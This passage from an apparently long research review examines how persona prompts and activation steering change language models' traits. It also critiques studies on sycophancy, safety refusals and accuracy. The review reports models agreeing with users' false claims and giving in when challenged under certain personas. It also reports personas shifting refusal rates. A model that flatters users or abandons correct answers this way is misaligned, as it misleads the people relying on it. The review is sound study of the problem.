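| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | Sycophancy: −0.05 to 0.32 |
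| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | Risk-taking: −0.14 to 0.20 |

The questionnaire answers moved strongly in the requested direction. Risk-taking didn't change detectably, and sycophancy rose significantly under some wordings but not others.

Traits the self-regulation persona didn't target also seemed to change. The coefficient for conscientiousness was 4.2 to 4.8, larger than the one for self-regulation itself. The coefficients for openness and agreeableness were negative, at −2.2 to −2.8 and −1.1 to −1.8. In a spillover table, the persona would appear to make a model more diligent, less curious and less kind.

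That reading goes beyond the data for two reasons. First, the analysis used all six questionnaire scores at once, so each coefficient describes one trait with the other five held constant. A negative coefficient for agreeableness therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agreeableness score fell. Second, the team didn't test openness or kindness behaviourally under this persona, so those side effects could be real. The experiment does show that a questionnaire score can change a lot without a clear change in a behaviour that psychologists would expect to go with it.

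A character can be warm and considerate without giving up its view on a moral dilemma, so the agreeable persona didn't strictly require more sycophancy. A test of behaviours closer to the persona's wording might have found a larger effect.

Han and colleagues also looked for links between traits and behaviour without the personas. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This was a hard test, because each model's answers came from three default prompts, three temperature settings (which control randomness) and repeated runs, so its traits probably varied little. Only the largest model in the Qwen family was clearly above chance, matching the human direction in 82% of cases.

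### Models recognise what an item measures

What a model says about itself may differ from what it does because, as the critics argue, it can answer questionnaire items consistently just by recognising their topic. "Has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness, but most conversations with users don't indicate a trait so clearly.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared how eight open models answer questionnaires about themselves with how they reply to users. To measure behaviour, the researchers used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. Human raters had already linked many of these replies to particular traits or values. The researchers calculated how likely the model was to produce each reply and used these probabilities to rank the traits. The resulting Big Five ranking correlated at 0.26 with the ranking from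 a 44-item questionnaire, while two different questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other.

This isn't because the replies are unrelated to the questionnaires. Among people who did both tasks, questionnaire scores predicted which replies they found similar to their own thinking.

The researchers then asked the models which trait each item measured. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the models averaged 0.83 for the 44-item questionnaire and 0.09 for the realistic requests and replies. People might also struggle with the realistic ones, since the labels on those items came from statistical links rather than the wording.

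Rewriting the questionnaire to make the trait behind each item less obvious gave a more direct test. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to accounted for 49% of the variation in a model's answers to the original items and 24% after the rewriting. Much of the apparent consistency therefore came from obvious wording.

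The study also tested demographic personas, such as an older person or someone with left-wing politics. The researchers measured how each persona changed a model's values, then compared the change with real differences between groups in a European survey. A match of 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite direction. The average match was 0.60 on a 40-item values questionnaire and −0.03 in the reply probabilities.

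After adjusting for scale, the personas changed the reply probabilities about half as much as they changed the questionnaire scores, but the changes in reply probabilities didn't follow the human pattern. A spillover table built from questionnaires could therefore miss a real change in behaviour or show one that didn't happen.

The probability measure gives longer replies lower scores because it adds up the log probabilities of all the words. A persona that makes a model terse could therefore raise the score of whichever values go with short replies. The gap between the default questionnaire and reply profiles remained after the researchers adjusted for length, but a study of bluntness would need to make that adjustment for every persona.

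### Decisions in place of self-description

Another approach is to infer the trait from a choice the model makes. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built 11 small decision tasks, each aimed at one narrow part of a Big Five trait, such as sociability or anxiety. The model first gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 grades the number and explanation together from 1 to 5, and the team converts the grade to the human scale.

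The team first tested the tasks on people. Over three rounds, they rewrote tasks that didn't correlate with people's self-reports and tested them again. The final correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team kept the tasks that correlated with self-reports and didn't test the final set on a new sample.

They then gave 14 models personas that were high or low on each Big Five trait, with a target score of 4 for high and 2 for low. In 12 of the models, decisions were further from the target than self-reports were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the target by 0.31 points on the questionnaire and 0.54 in its decisions. The averages across all 14 models were 0.44 and 0.59.

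Yang and colleagues emphasise the gap, but the same numbers show that the personas changed decisions considerably. If a model ignored its persona, its score would be the same under the high and low versions. Any score between 2 and 4 is a total of 2 points away from the two targets, which makes an average miss of 1. The actual average was 0.59, so the high and low personas must have differed by at least:

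2 − (2 × 0.59) = 0.82 points

This is at least two-fifths of the difference that the prompts specified, which seems to conflict with *The Personality Illusion*, which found almost no change in behaviour. The decision tasks were much closer to the traits in the personas, and this probably explains part of the discrepancy. The grading may also explain part of it, because a model playing an anxious character could choose an ordinary number but write an anxious explanation, and the grader would see both.

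The gap also depends on how much the prompt draws attention to the persona. When the team asked models to state their persona's traits, identify which ones the situation involved, and plan an action consistent with them, the average gap between self-reports and decisions fell by 21%. In a comparison on seven models, reminding them of the persona was enough to produce most of the reduction. A questionnaire item may act as a similar reminder, because it names the trait just before the model answers.

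When a persona instruction changes a questionnaire score for a trait it didn't target, that is a reason to test the matching behaviour. The score change doesn't show how much the behaviour changed, or reliably show in which direction. An unchanged score isn't good evidence of safety either. *ActTraitBench* compares scores only with the targets in the personas and doesn't report side effects on other traits, so it doesn't show whether spillover in scores matches spillover in behaviour.

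### Factors in the working records of agents

Decision tasks still start from human traits, whereas Zhao and colleagues looked for traits in the records that AI agents leave as they do tasks such as fixing software or searching the web. They collected 345,667 records from 21 public benchmarks and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models.

For each record, they calculated 318 features of two types. Some describe actions, such as how often the agent plans or how often it moves from evaluating to planning. The others describe language, such as the percentage of pronouns or negations. The team kept 79 features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. Separate factor analyses of the actions and the language gave six factors:

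- *Planful*: stating the next step at almost every turn.
- *Deliberate*: analysing what has just happened before acting.
- *Talkative*: writing in full sentences instead of terse notes.
- *Responsible*: using words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks".
- *Energetic*: narrating the work with phrases like "let me check" and "Great".
- *Absolutist*: using many negations and words like "all" and "never".

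Some of these factors are narrower than their names. Newer models score much lower on "responsible" (a correlation of −0.68 with release date), but the lower score reflects less sociable language rather than less care.

To test stability, the team removed each of the 12 task types in turn and repeated the analysis. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared every time, with an average similarity of 0.99. The language factors were less stable, and only six of the 12 repeats produced exactly four of them. The absolutist factor was the least stable. Its similarity fell to 0.61 without the software engineering tasks, and it had no counterpart without the dialogue tasks.

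The action factors are stable partly because of how they were built. Many of the features behind "planful" count the same label in different ways, such as planning early in the task, planning late and planning twice in a row, so they would rise and fall together in almost any sample. The labels are also rough. An AI model assigned them, and its agreement with a person on 56 steps was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

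The factors had almost no relation to self-reported personality. Their average absolute correlation with Big Five scores was 0.11, and none of the correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests. Energetic language and self-reported extraversion correlated at 0.07. Contreras found a similar gap between self-report and behavior in chat replies, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on one type of task.

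### Using behavioural factors to compare personas

Neither Contreras nor Zhao's team has used their factors to compare personas, and Zhao's method would need to change to do so. Each agent runs inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools and instructions, and the team subtracts the average effect of each harness to isolate the model. A persona instruction would normally be part of the harness, so a spillover study would have to keep the differences between harnesses that this step removes. It could run one model on the same tasks with and without "be blunt", keeping the rest of the harness the same.

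A developer could reuse Contreras's prompts and rating statements for a chatbot, and have people rate the replies without knowing which persona produced them. This would need more ratings than he collected, because his median of 37 per model gave a reliability of only 0.62 for guardedness and 0.31 for verbosity. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 would take about 90 ratings per persona for guardedness and about 330 for verbosity, assuming that personas differ from each other as much as his models did.

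## Persona prompts tested on sycophancy, safety and ability

Several teams have given one model several personas and compared how it behaved on the same tasks, which Contreras and Zhao's team did not do. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite under seven conditions. The control had no persona. Five conditions each used a system prompt of two or three sentences describing a character high in one Big Five trait. The seventh, Skeptic, described a character who is "skeptical, direct, and challenging", prefers "correctness over politeness" and doesn't accept claims at face value. Skeptic is the closest of the personas in these experiments to "be blunt".

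The models did five tasks with 20 questions each: school maths, finding bugs in code, creative ideas, critical analysis and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a user confidently stated something false, and the model either corrected the user or agreed. The table shows how often each model agreed, starting with the persona under which Nova agreed most.

| Persona | Nova Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
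|---|---|---|
| High extraversion | 50% | 15% |
| High neuroticism | 45% | 20% |
| High openness | 45% | 15% |
| High conscientiousness | 40% | 15% |
| High agreeableness | 35% | 15% |
| None (control) | 30% | 15% |
| Skeptic | 5% | 15% |

The team concludes that Claude has an "alignment floor", a level of alignment that it keeps under any persona, and that Nova has none. They propose that developers subtract a model's lowest sycophancy rate across personas from its highest, and treat the model as safe to customise if the gap is under 10 points. Claude's gap is 5 points and Nova's is 45.

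Skeptic's result on Nova is useful to anyone who wants a blunt assistant, but it is hardly spillover, because the prompt tells the model to question assumptions and point out flaws, and the test measures whether it does. The user's claims were also all false, so a model that disputed everything would get a perfect score. A developer would need to add true claims to learn whether the persona makes the model more accurate or only more argumentative. Skeptic also differs from the Grok prompt that xAI blamed, which combined a frank character with instructions to match the tone of the thread.

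### What 20 questions can show

Each of the 20 questions counts for 5 percentage points. Nova agreed with 6 false claims in the control condition and 10 under the extraversion prompt. The paper's p-value of 0.17 for this difference is the probability of an increase at least this large if the prompt had no effect. That calculation excludes decreases. The team calls the extraversion result counterintuitive, so they had no reason to rule out a decrease beforehand. Counting both directions gives p = 0.33 for extraversion and raises the p-value for Skeptic from 0.046 to 0.09.

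Zhang's team acknowledge that single comparisons are weak and rely instead on the fact that all five Big Five prompts raised Nova's sycophancy. They put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.5⁵ = 3.1%, which assumes that the five comparisons are independent. But all five use the same control result, so if Nova happened to do well in the control condition, every persona would look harmful. If there were no real differences between the six conditions, each would be equally likely to have the lowest rate, and the control would come out lowest about one time in six (somewhat less often if ties are possible).

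The differences among those six conditions are also small for samples of this size. If Nova's true sycophancy rate in all six were 41%, its average across them, chance would produce differences at least this large about four times in five. The data therefore don't support the paper's claim that extraversion does more damage than agreeableness, which is based on a difference of three answers. The team would have needed about 93 questions per persona to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 50%.

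The evidence for the Skeptic result is stronger. Under that prompt, Nova agreed with 1 false claim out of 20, compared with 49 out of 120 in the other six conditions combined (p ≈ 0.002). Any of the seven conditions could have stood out by chance, so it's fair to multiply the p-value by seven, which still gives only about 0.01.

Claude agreed with exactly three of the 20 false claims in six of the seven conditions, which would be very unlikely if its answers varied at random. It probably failed on the same three questions each time, which would mean the personas changed almost none of its answers. However, 20 questions are a small sample, and agreeing with 3 of them is compatible with a true rate of agreement with users' false claims anywhere from 3% to 38%.

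The proposed 10-point limit is too strict for a test this short. If a model's true sycophancy rate were 41% under all seven personas, and each persona were tested on 20 independent questions, the gap between the highest and lowest results would average about 30 points. A model unaffected by the personas would therefore usually fail.

The comparison also can't show that alignment training explains the difference between Claude and Nova, because the models differ in much else, including general ability. The paper reports almost no correlation (0.006) between persona effects on the two models across 35 combinations of persona and task. But each effect comes from 20 questions, and both models got every maths question right, so noise could hide a fairly strong correlation. Hunter's team had much more data per trait and found strong agreement between two models.

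### A worked spillover table

Zhang's team also gave each model a ten-item Big Five test under each prompt. Subtracting the control scores gives a real spillover table. This one is for Nova, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control score | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| High openness | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
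| High conscientiousness | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| High extraversion | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 | −1 |
| High agreeableness | 0 | 0 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| High neuroticism | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Skeptic | −1 | 0 | +1 | −3 | +1 |

Openness started at 4 and could rise by only 1 point, while extraversion started at 2 and could rise by 3. This may be why the openness prompt seems to affect extraversion more than openness. Nova's conscientiousness was already at the maximum, so the conscientiousness prompt couldn't raise it. Feng's team divide the side effects by the change in the target trait, which in this case would mean dividing by zero.

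A baseline at the end of the scale can also hide an effect in other kinds of test. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) used a baseline persona that described someone who prefers safe options. With this persona, all eight models chose the safe option on all 30 items, so a prompt to be cautious couldn't make their choices safer. A prompt to seek risk raised the probability of the bold option by 0.59 on average.

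The ten-item test measures each trait with two items, one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed, which cancels a general tendency to agree. With only two items, a one-point change on either moves the trait score by 0.5, so the half-point entries in the table could come from one slightly different answer. Nova's neuroticism score fell under the prompt meant to raise it, perhaps because the prompt describes a careful character more than an anxious one.

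The largest off-diagonal change, Skeptic's −3 on agreeableness, is mostly a direct result of the instruction. The two agreeableness items measure whether the respondent is generally trusting and whether they tend to find fault with others. The prompt instructs the model to question claims and look for weaknesses, so a model that follows it should score low on both. Only the one-point changes in openness, extraversion and neuroticism remain as possible spillover, and two items per trait are too few to establish any of them.

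Claude's extraversion score rose by 0.5 to 2 points under all five personas for which it completed the test, even when the prompt described a methodical character who double-checks everything. Having any persona may have been enough to change those answers. Under the neuroticism prompt, Claude refused to take the test on the grounds that AI doesn't have human personality traits. A developer should record a refusal as missing data rather than as no change.

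The Skeptic prompt lowered Claude's agreeableness by 1.5 points but left its sycophancy at 15%. Here again, a persona changed questionnaire answers without a matching change in behaviour.

### Agreeable characters and sycophancy

A much larger experiment contradicts the idea that agreeableness matters little. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each model rated how agreeable each persona was, then answered 4,950 prompts as that persona. In the prompts, a user stated an opinion and asked the model to agree.

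In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B but was negative (−0.48) in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model tested.

However, in the same nine models, the average persona was less sycophantic than the generic assistant. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 without a persona and 0.05 on average with one, on a scale where 1 means agreeing every time. A developer who replaced the generic assistant with a moderately friendly character might see sycophancy fall, even though friendlier personas were more sycophantic than unfriendly ones in these models.

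Part of that drop may come from the scoring. Shah and colleagues classified replies by matching keywords and patterns, which could miss when a character endorses an opinion in colourful language. The prompts also asked for agreement with opinions, while Zhang's team used factual errors, and a persona could affect one but not the other. These prompts don't show what training a model to be warm would do, because training is a different intervention.

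### Big Five prompts on safety and knowledge tests

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) used the adjective list from Serapio-García's experiments to set one personality trait at a time to high, medium or low. The study tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, moral judgement and sycophancy.

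Low conscientiousness had by far the largest effects. The prompt described the character as "extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and so on. The team checked the result by rewriting the prompts in several tones and word orders. Averaged over these versions, the scores were:

| Test | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 86.2% | 82.2% |
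| Common misconceptions, correct answers | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| Everyday moral judgement, correct answers | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| Giving in when a user disputes an answer | 29.3% | 76.1% |

The paper's main text describes losses of 20 to 40 points on safety tests. Apart from the sycophancy result, the averages are smaller, even though they compare the two extremes with each other instead of with a neutral prompt. The original wording may have been unusually effective. The paper's figures for general knowledge are also inconsistent. Its table shows a gap of 4 points, but a worked example uses scores of 84.6% and 70.0%.

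The 47-point rise in giving in is the most striking result, but the first adjective in the prompt is "unsure". An extremely unsure character ought to back down when challenged, and a careless one ought to give wrong answers, so the model was more or less following the instruction. The experiment shows that a personality description can make a model much less reliable, which matters for security, but a company that asks for a relaxed tone isn't asking the model to be careless. One of the tests that Fitz and colleagues count as a safety measure covers knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so a lower score on it isn't a safety failure.

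Extraversion is a better example of spillover, because none of its adjectives concerns accuracy. The high-extraversion prompt lowered accuracy on questions about common misconceptions by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3, but had little effect on general knowledge. This gives some support to Zhang's suspicion about enthusiastic personas, though the test was multiple-choice and did not measure sycophancy toward a user.

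The effects of separate traits don't add up predictably. Low conscientiousness alone caused what the team calls substantial drops in general knowledge. A persona that combined it with low agreeableness and high neuroticism lost less than 3 points on general knowledge but 26.4 points on moral judgement in GPT-4.1. Zhang's team suggest putting a Skeptic prompt underneath the user's chosen persona to keep the model honest in any tone. They haven't tested this, and the two prompts may not keep their separate effects when combined.

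The team's questionnaire scores provide a much fuller spillover table than the ten-item test, because they come from a 300-item Big Five test and a 27-item Dark Triad test. These are four of GPT-4.1's rows, converted to points on the five-point scale:

| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | −0.57 | −2.95 | −0.48 | −1.28 | +1.38 | +0.45 |
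| Low agreeableness | −1.42 | −1.37 | −0.58 | −3.13 | 0.00 | +3.23 |
| High extraversion | +0.45 | −0.20 | +1.55 | −0.45 | −0.62 | +1.56 |
| Medium openness | −0.95 | −1.05 | −0.45 | −1.10 | +0.53 | +1.67 |

In the last row, GPT-4.1 was asked to be neither high nor low in openness, and it almost certainly started answering 3 to nearly everything. Adding the changes to the baseline scores shows that psychopathy rose from 1.33 to 3.00, conscientiousness fell from 4.05 to 3.00, and every other score also ended within 0.03 of 3. Its answers under medium conscientiousness and medium agreeableness were almost identical. The apparent drop in conscientiousness and kindness and the large rise in psychopathy are therefore the result of a response bias toward the middle of the scale. Equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items wouldn't have removed this bias, because answering 3 to everything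 gives a score of 3 on any scale.

The result in the high-extraversion row is harder to dismiss, because psychopathy rose as much as extraversion did while agreeableness fell only slightly. Some of the rise in psychopathy may come from items about danger and thrills, since the prompt describes the character as daring.

Professional roles can also improve one behaviour and harm another. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest descriptions and to 66.3% with the longest. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark, and the longest description again had the largest effect. A developer who strengthens a persona may therefore also increase its side effects.

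These results all come from personas set by prompts. *Persona Non Grata* found that a persona's safety ranking depends on how developers impose it, and that a character among the safest when set by a system prompt can be among the most dangerous when imposed by steering.

### Neutral wordings as a placebo

A persona prompt both describes a character and adds text to the model's input. Zhang's control had no persona text, so it can't separate the effects of the two. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends a control similar to a medical placebo. The researcher measures what share of the prompt's tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads) an edit has changed, then has a model paraphrase the original prompt to a similar extent without changing its meaning. If the edit's meaning matters, the edit should have a larger effect than the paraphrase. The paper also tests a simpler placebo, an irrelevant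 sentence at the start of the prompt. This suits personas well because a persona instruction usually adds text to an otherwise unchanged prompt.

Irrelevant sentences in a prompt can have large effects on accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with prompts such as "Your favorite color is green" or a statement of the model's name. Accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst of many combinations of model, task and detail, so a typical effect is much smaller. Still, a 5-point drop in accuracy under a persona may be no larger than the drop from mentioning a favourite colour.

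Using 30 wordings of "helpful assistant" as a control, Luz de Araujo and Roth showed that personas have effects beyond phrasing, but the size of those effects varied greatly by model. Averaged over three tests, the gap between the best and worst persona was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.58 for GPT-4. They also found very different refusal rates for personas that mean the same thing, such as "gay person" and "homosexual person", so testing a single wording of a persona is as unreliable as testing a single wording of the control.

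It is also useful to compare a persona with an unrelated one. Hu and colleagues found that in models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, every persona improved scores on reasoning, coding and science, whatever its expertise. They attribute the gain to the longer prompt. Without testing unrelated personas, they might have credited the improvement in coding to the expertise of a "coding expert" persona.

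### Personas fade in long conversations

Most of these tests measure the first reply, but a persona instruction's influence weakens as a conversation goes on. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions each time to measure how its length changed the answers.

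The characters gradually lost their style, and their Big Five scores moved towards those of the same model with no persona. This happened faster when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they interviewed the character about itself. The effect was smaller in larger models, but it occurred in all of them. The conversations were well within the length each model can read, so the persona instruction hadn't been cut off. The team suggests that the growing conversation dilutes the instruction's influence.

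At the start, models with personas were more likely than the control to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. Over the conversation, their refusals of harmful requests rose towards the control's level. In the interview conversations, they also refused more harmless requests. Testing only first replies may therefore overstate a persona's risk in long conversations, though real conversations rarely last close to 100 rounds.

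Newer models also drift from their personas during a conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four AI judges rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54, looking only at the latest four messages. With no further instructions, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages, 14 of them from the student.

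The team compared several ways to slow this decline, which they measured from the point where reminders could first take effect:

- Repeating the full persona description slowed it by 35–38%.
- A two-sentence reminder of the persona slowed it by 22–27%.
- Instructions written by another model, which saw which symptoms had faded, slowed it by 87%.

The last method had an advantage because the model writing the instructions was given the judges' ratings for each symptom, so its instructions could target exactly what the judges would score next. Sending a reminder only after the persona had measurably faded worked no better overall than sending reminders on a fixed schedule.

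Some of the decline may come from changes in the topic rather than in the persona. A student who is talking about weekend plans has fewer chances to mention lost homework. *Stable Personas* (2026), an earlier study of 18-message conversations, acknowledges this possibility. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found a decline in free conversations but detected none in scripted ones, which fits this explanation.

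Questionnaires can miss the fading. In that study's free conversations, the symptoms the models reported stayed stable while the judges saw fewer and fewer signs of them. *Stable Personas* points out that a model answering a questionnaire can draw directly on the persona description, whereas judges have to infer the persona from what the model writes.

The control conversation for a spillover table should be as long as the persona conversation, because a model's behaviour can change over many rounds even without a persona. A developer could fill in the table after 1, 10 and 30 rounds. These studies used detailed characters, so they don't show how quickly a short instruction such as "be blunt" would fade, or whether its side effects would fade at the same rate as the bluntness.

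## What happens to the other traits when one is pushed by degrees

Zhang's ten-item table shows Nova's traits under each persona, but not how they change as a persona gets stronger. A side effect could grow steadily or appear only when the persona becomes extreme. Prompts are poorly suited to testing this, because words like "a bit" and "extremely" don't mark equal steps. Steering makes the strength of the push a number. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, 2026) used it to raise and lower each Big Five trait gradually in 13 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and scored all five traits at each step.

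### Building the steering vector

For each trait, the team started with 1,000 short first-person statements. Half were ones that a person high in the trait would identify with, such as "I like to see the best in others" for agreeableness, and half were ones that the person would reject. The team entered each statement as the model's own reply to "Tell me about yourself" and recorded the activations at every layer (one of the successive stages of the model's computation). At each layer, the steering vector is half the difference between the two averages:

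v = (average activations for the trait − average activations against it) / 2

While the model writes a reply, the software adds a multiple of this vector at one layer:

new activations = old activations + α × v

A strength (α) of 1 corresponds to half the distance between the two averages. This makes strengths comparable between layers, whose activations can differ greatly in size. Researchers build persona vectors for harmful traits in a similar way.

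The team increased the strength, α, one unit at a time at every layer until the replies stopped being fluent, then kept the layer and strength with the largest effect. For raising openness in Gemma 3 12B, these were layer 26 and a strength of 8. In Qwen3 1.7B, conscientiousness started at 3.7 on a five-point scale, and the best settings raised it to 5.0 or lowered it to 1.4.

### Ten steps and five scores

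For each trait and direction, the team then tested ten equally spaced strengths, from zero to the best one. At each strength, the model answered open-ended questions about what it would do in invented situations. GPT-5.1 had written these questions from the items of a 120-item Big Five test. The replies began with "I would" and ran to at most 64 tokens. Five text classifiers, one per trait, scored them from 1 to 5. The models also took the 120-item test while the team searched for the best settings, but its scores showed no clear pattern across layers, so the analysis uses the open-ended replies.

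Each model therefore has 50 trends, ten for the trait being pushed and 40 for the others. The team fitted a straight line to each trend and calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for:

| Fit of the straight line | Target trait (130 trends) | Other traits (520 trends) |
|---|---|---|
| R² of at least 0.95 | 48% | 13% |
| R² of at least 0.85 | 89% | 41% |
| R² of at least 0.75 | 96% | 56% |

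The target trait usually changed in step with the strength of the push. *The Steerable Self* also found that adding vectors to the activations of small Llama models raised and lowered Big Five traits consistently as the vectors' strength increased.

The other traits followed a straight line much less closely, but the percentages don't show why. R² is low when a trait hardly moves, because the line has only noise to fit. It is also low when a trait rises sharply and then falls back, which would be a serious side effect.

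The scoring also favours the target trait. Each classifier was trained on the same 1,000 statements used to produce the trait's vector, so the vector pushes replies towards those statements and the classifier measures how closely the replies resemble them. The classifiers score replies without the question, and the team says these scores measure behaviour through style. If agreeable and conscientious statements sound alike, one change in style could raise both scores. GPT-5.1 later graded replies alongside the question, but only to compare how strongly different methods moved the target trait.

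In that comparison, steering beat a standard personality prompt in 11 models. The team didn't measure side effects under the prompt, so the study doesn't show which method causes more of them for the same change in the target trait.

### The leakage score measures consistency

Blas and colleagues summarise the side effects in a five-by-five matrix, M. Its rows are the traits they pushed and its columns are the traits they scored:

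M(i, j) = (r when pushing trait i up + r when pushing trait i down) / 2

Here r is the correlation, across the ten steps, between the scores on traits i and j. The leakage score, λ, ignores the signs and averages the four other traits in each row, then the five rows:

λ = (1/5) × Σᵢ [(1/4) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ |M(i, j)|]

Leakage was 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 1.7B, 0.6 in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, and 0.4 in Qwen3 8B. The paper describes λ as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but an average of correlations can't measure that. A correlation shows how consistently two scores move together, whatever the distance. In this invented example, a researcher pushes openness through four steps:

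| | Openness (target) | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| Step 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.09 |
| Step 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.06 |
| Step 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.15 |
| Correlation with openness | | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Change per point of openness | | 0.42 | 0.042 |

Agreeableness rises by 1.5 points and conscientiousness by only 0.15, yet each contributes 0.87 to the leakage score. Users would probably notice the first change but probably not the second. A measure of how far traits move would average the slopes in the last row instead. So a λ of 0.7 can't be compared with the finding by Hunter's team that off-target traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target.

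The paper also concludes from these results that the vectors affect the target trait most strongly. That may well be true, but a trait's correlation with itself is always 1, so no other trait could have scored higher.

### What the linearity filter does to the score

Only trends with an R² of at least 0.75 entered the matrix. This cutoff excludes traits that stayed still, which is what a developer hopes the other traits will do. In Gemma 3 27B, only 22 of the 50 trends met the cutoff, and at least five of those were for target traits.

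The filter also sets a minimum for every correlation that remains. If two scores each have an R² of at least 0.75 with the steering strength, each has a correlation with it of at least √0.75 = 0.87, ignoring signs. Two scores that both follow the strength this closely can't differ much from each other. The weakest possible correlation between them is:

0.87 × 0.87 − √((1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.75)) = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5

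A leakage score of 0.6 is therefore only slightly above the lowest value that the individual correlations could have.

Qwen3 8B's score of 0.4 is below that minimum, probably because the formula averages the upward and downward pushes before taking the absolute value. If agreeableness rises whether openness is pushed up or down, the two correlations might be 0.9 and −0.9, which average to zero, so a large side effect disappears from the score. Unless the team counted missing entries as zeros, a λ below 0.5 means that some traits had correlations with opposite signs for the two directions. The model with the lowest of these leakage scores may simply have side effects that depend more on the direction of the push.

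### Stability and plasticity

People's Big Five scores are correlated, and some psychologists group the traits into two broader factors, the *Big Two*. *Stability* combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism. *Plasticity* combines extraversion and openness. Blas and colleagues checked four pairs of traits for this pattern. They counted a pair as matching only if all its available correlations had the expected sign, regardless of which trait they pushed or in which direction.

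| Pair | Expected relation | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Positive | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Negative | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Positive | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Negative | 1 |

Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B matched on three of the four pairs, but no model matched on all four. The team suggests this may reflect a gap between what the models learned and human psychology.

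Ten matches out of 13 is strong agreement, because random signs would all be right only one time in 16 when all four correlations for a pair are available. The near-total failure of neuroticism and conscientiousness is more surprising. One possible reason is that an anxious character talks about checking and preparing, which a classifier could also score as conscientious.

The comparison with people is also indirect, because the Big Two come from differences between people, while steering changes a single model. Studies that follow the same people as their traits change would be a closer comparison. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence about what models have learned, but it gives developers another reason not to predict side effects from human correlations, which were also poor predictors in Hunter's experiments.

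### Traits that come with an occupation

Developers often give a model a job instead of a trait, and the job can imply a personality. Reusens and colleagues gave five models one occupation from each of six broad categories, then assessed the models' personalities from questionnaires, essays, social media posts and chat replies. Qwen 2.5 32B came across as extraverted in every occupation except economist, where it was more introverted.

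This is better evidence of a stereotype than the consistency scores are, because a model's defaults can't explain a difference between jobs. But it comes from one occupation out of six, and a proper test would use several occupations of each kind.

Mood and politics also affected personality. A sad persona was more introverted, less conscientious and less open than a happy one. Economically right-wing and socially authoritarian personas were less agreeable than their opposites. The sad persona was also more likely to seem to have an artistic job, and the happy persona a social one.

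Qwen 2.5 32B expressed a more consistent personality when the prompt gave only an occupation (inconsistency score 0.15) than when it described the personality (0.25). This is partly because the described personalities included antagonistic and careless characters, which the models sustained poorly. When given only an occupation, a model can keep its usual pleasant character.

### Separate directions for separate traits

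Spillover would be easier to avoid if each trait had its own direction in the activations, at right angles (*orthogonal*) to those of the other four. Moving along one direction would then leave the positions along the others unchanged, at least at that layer.

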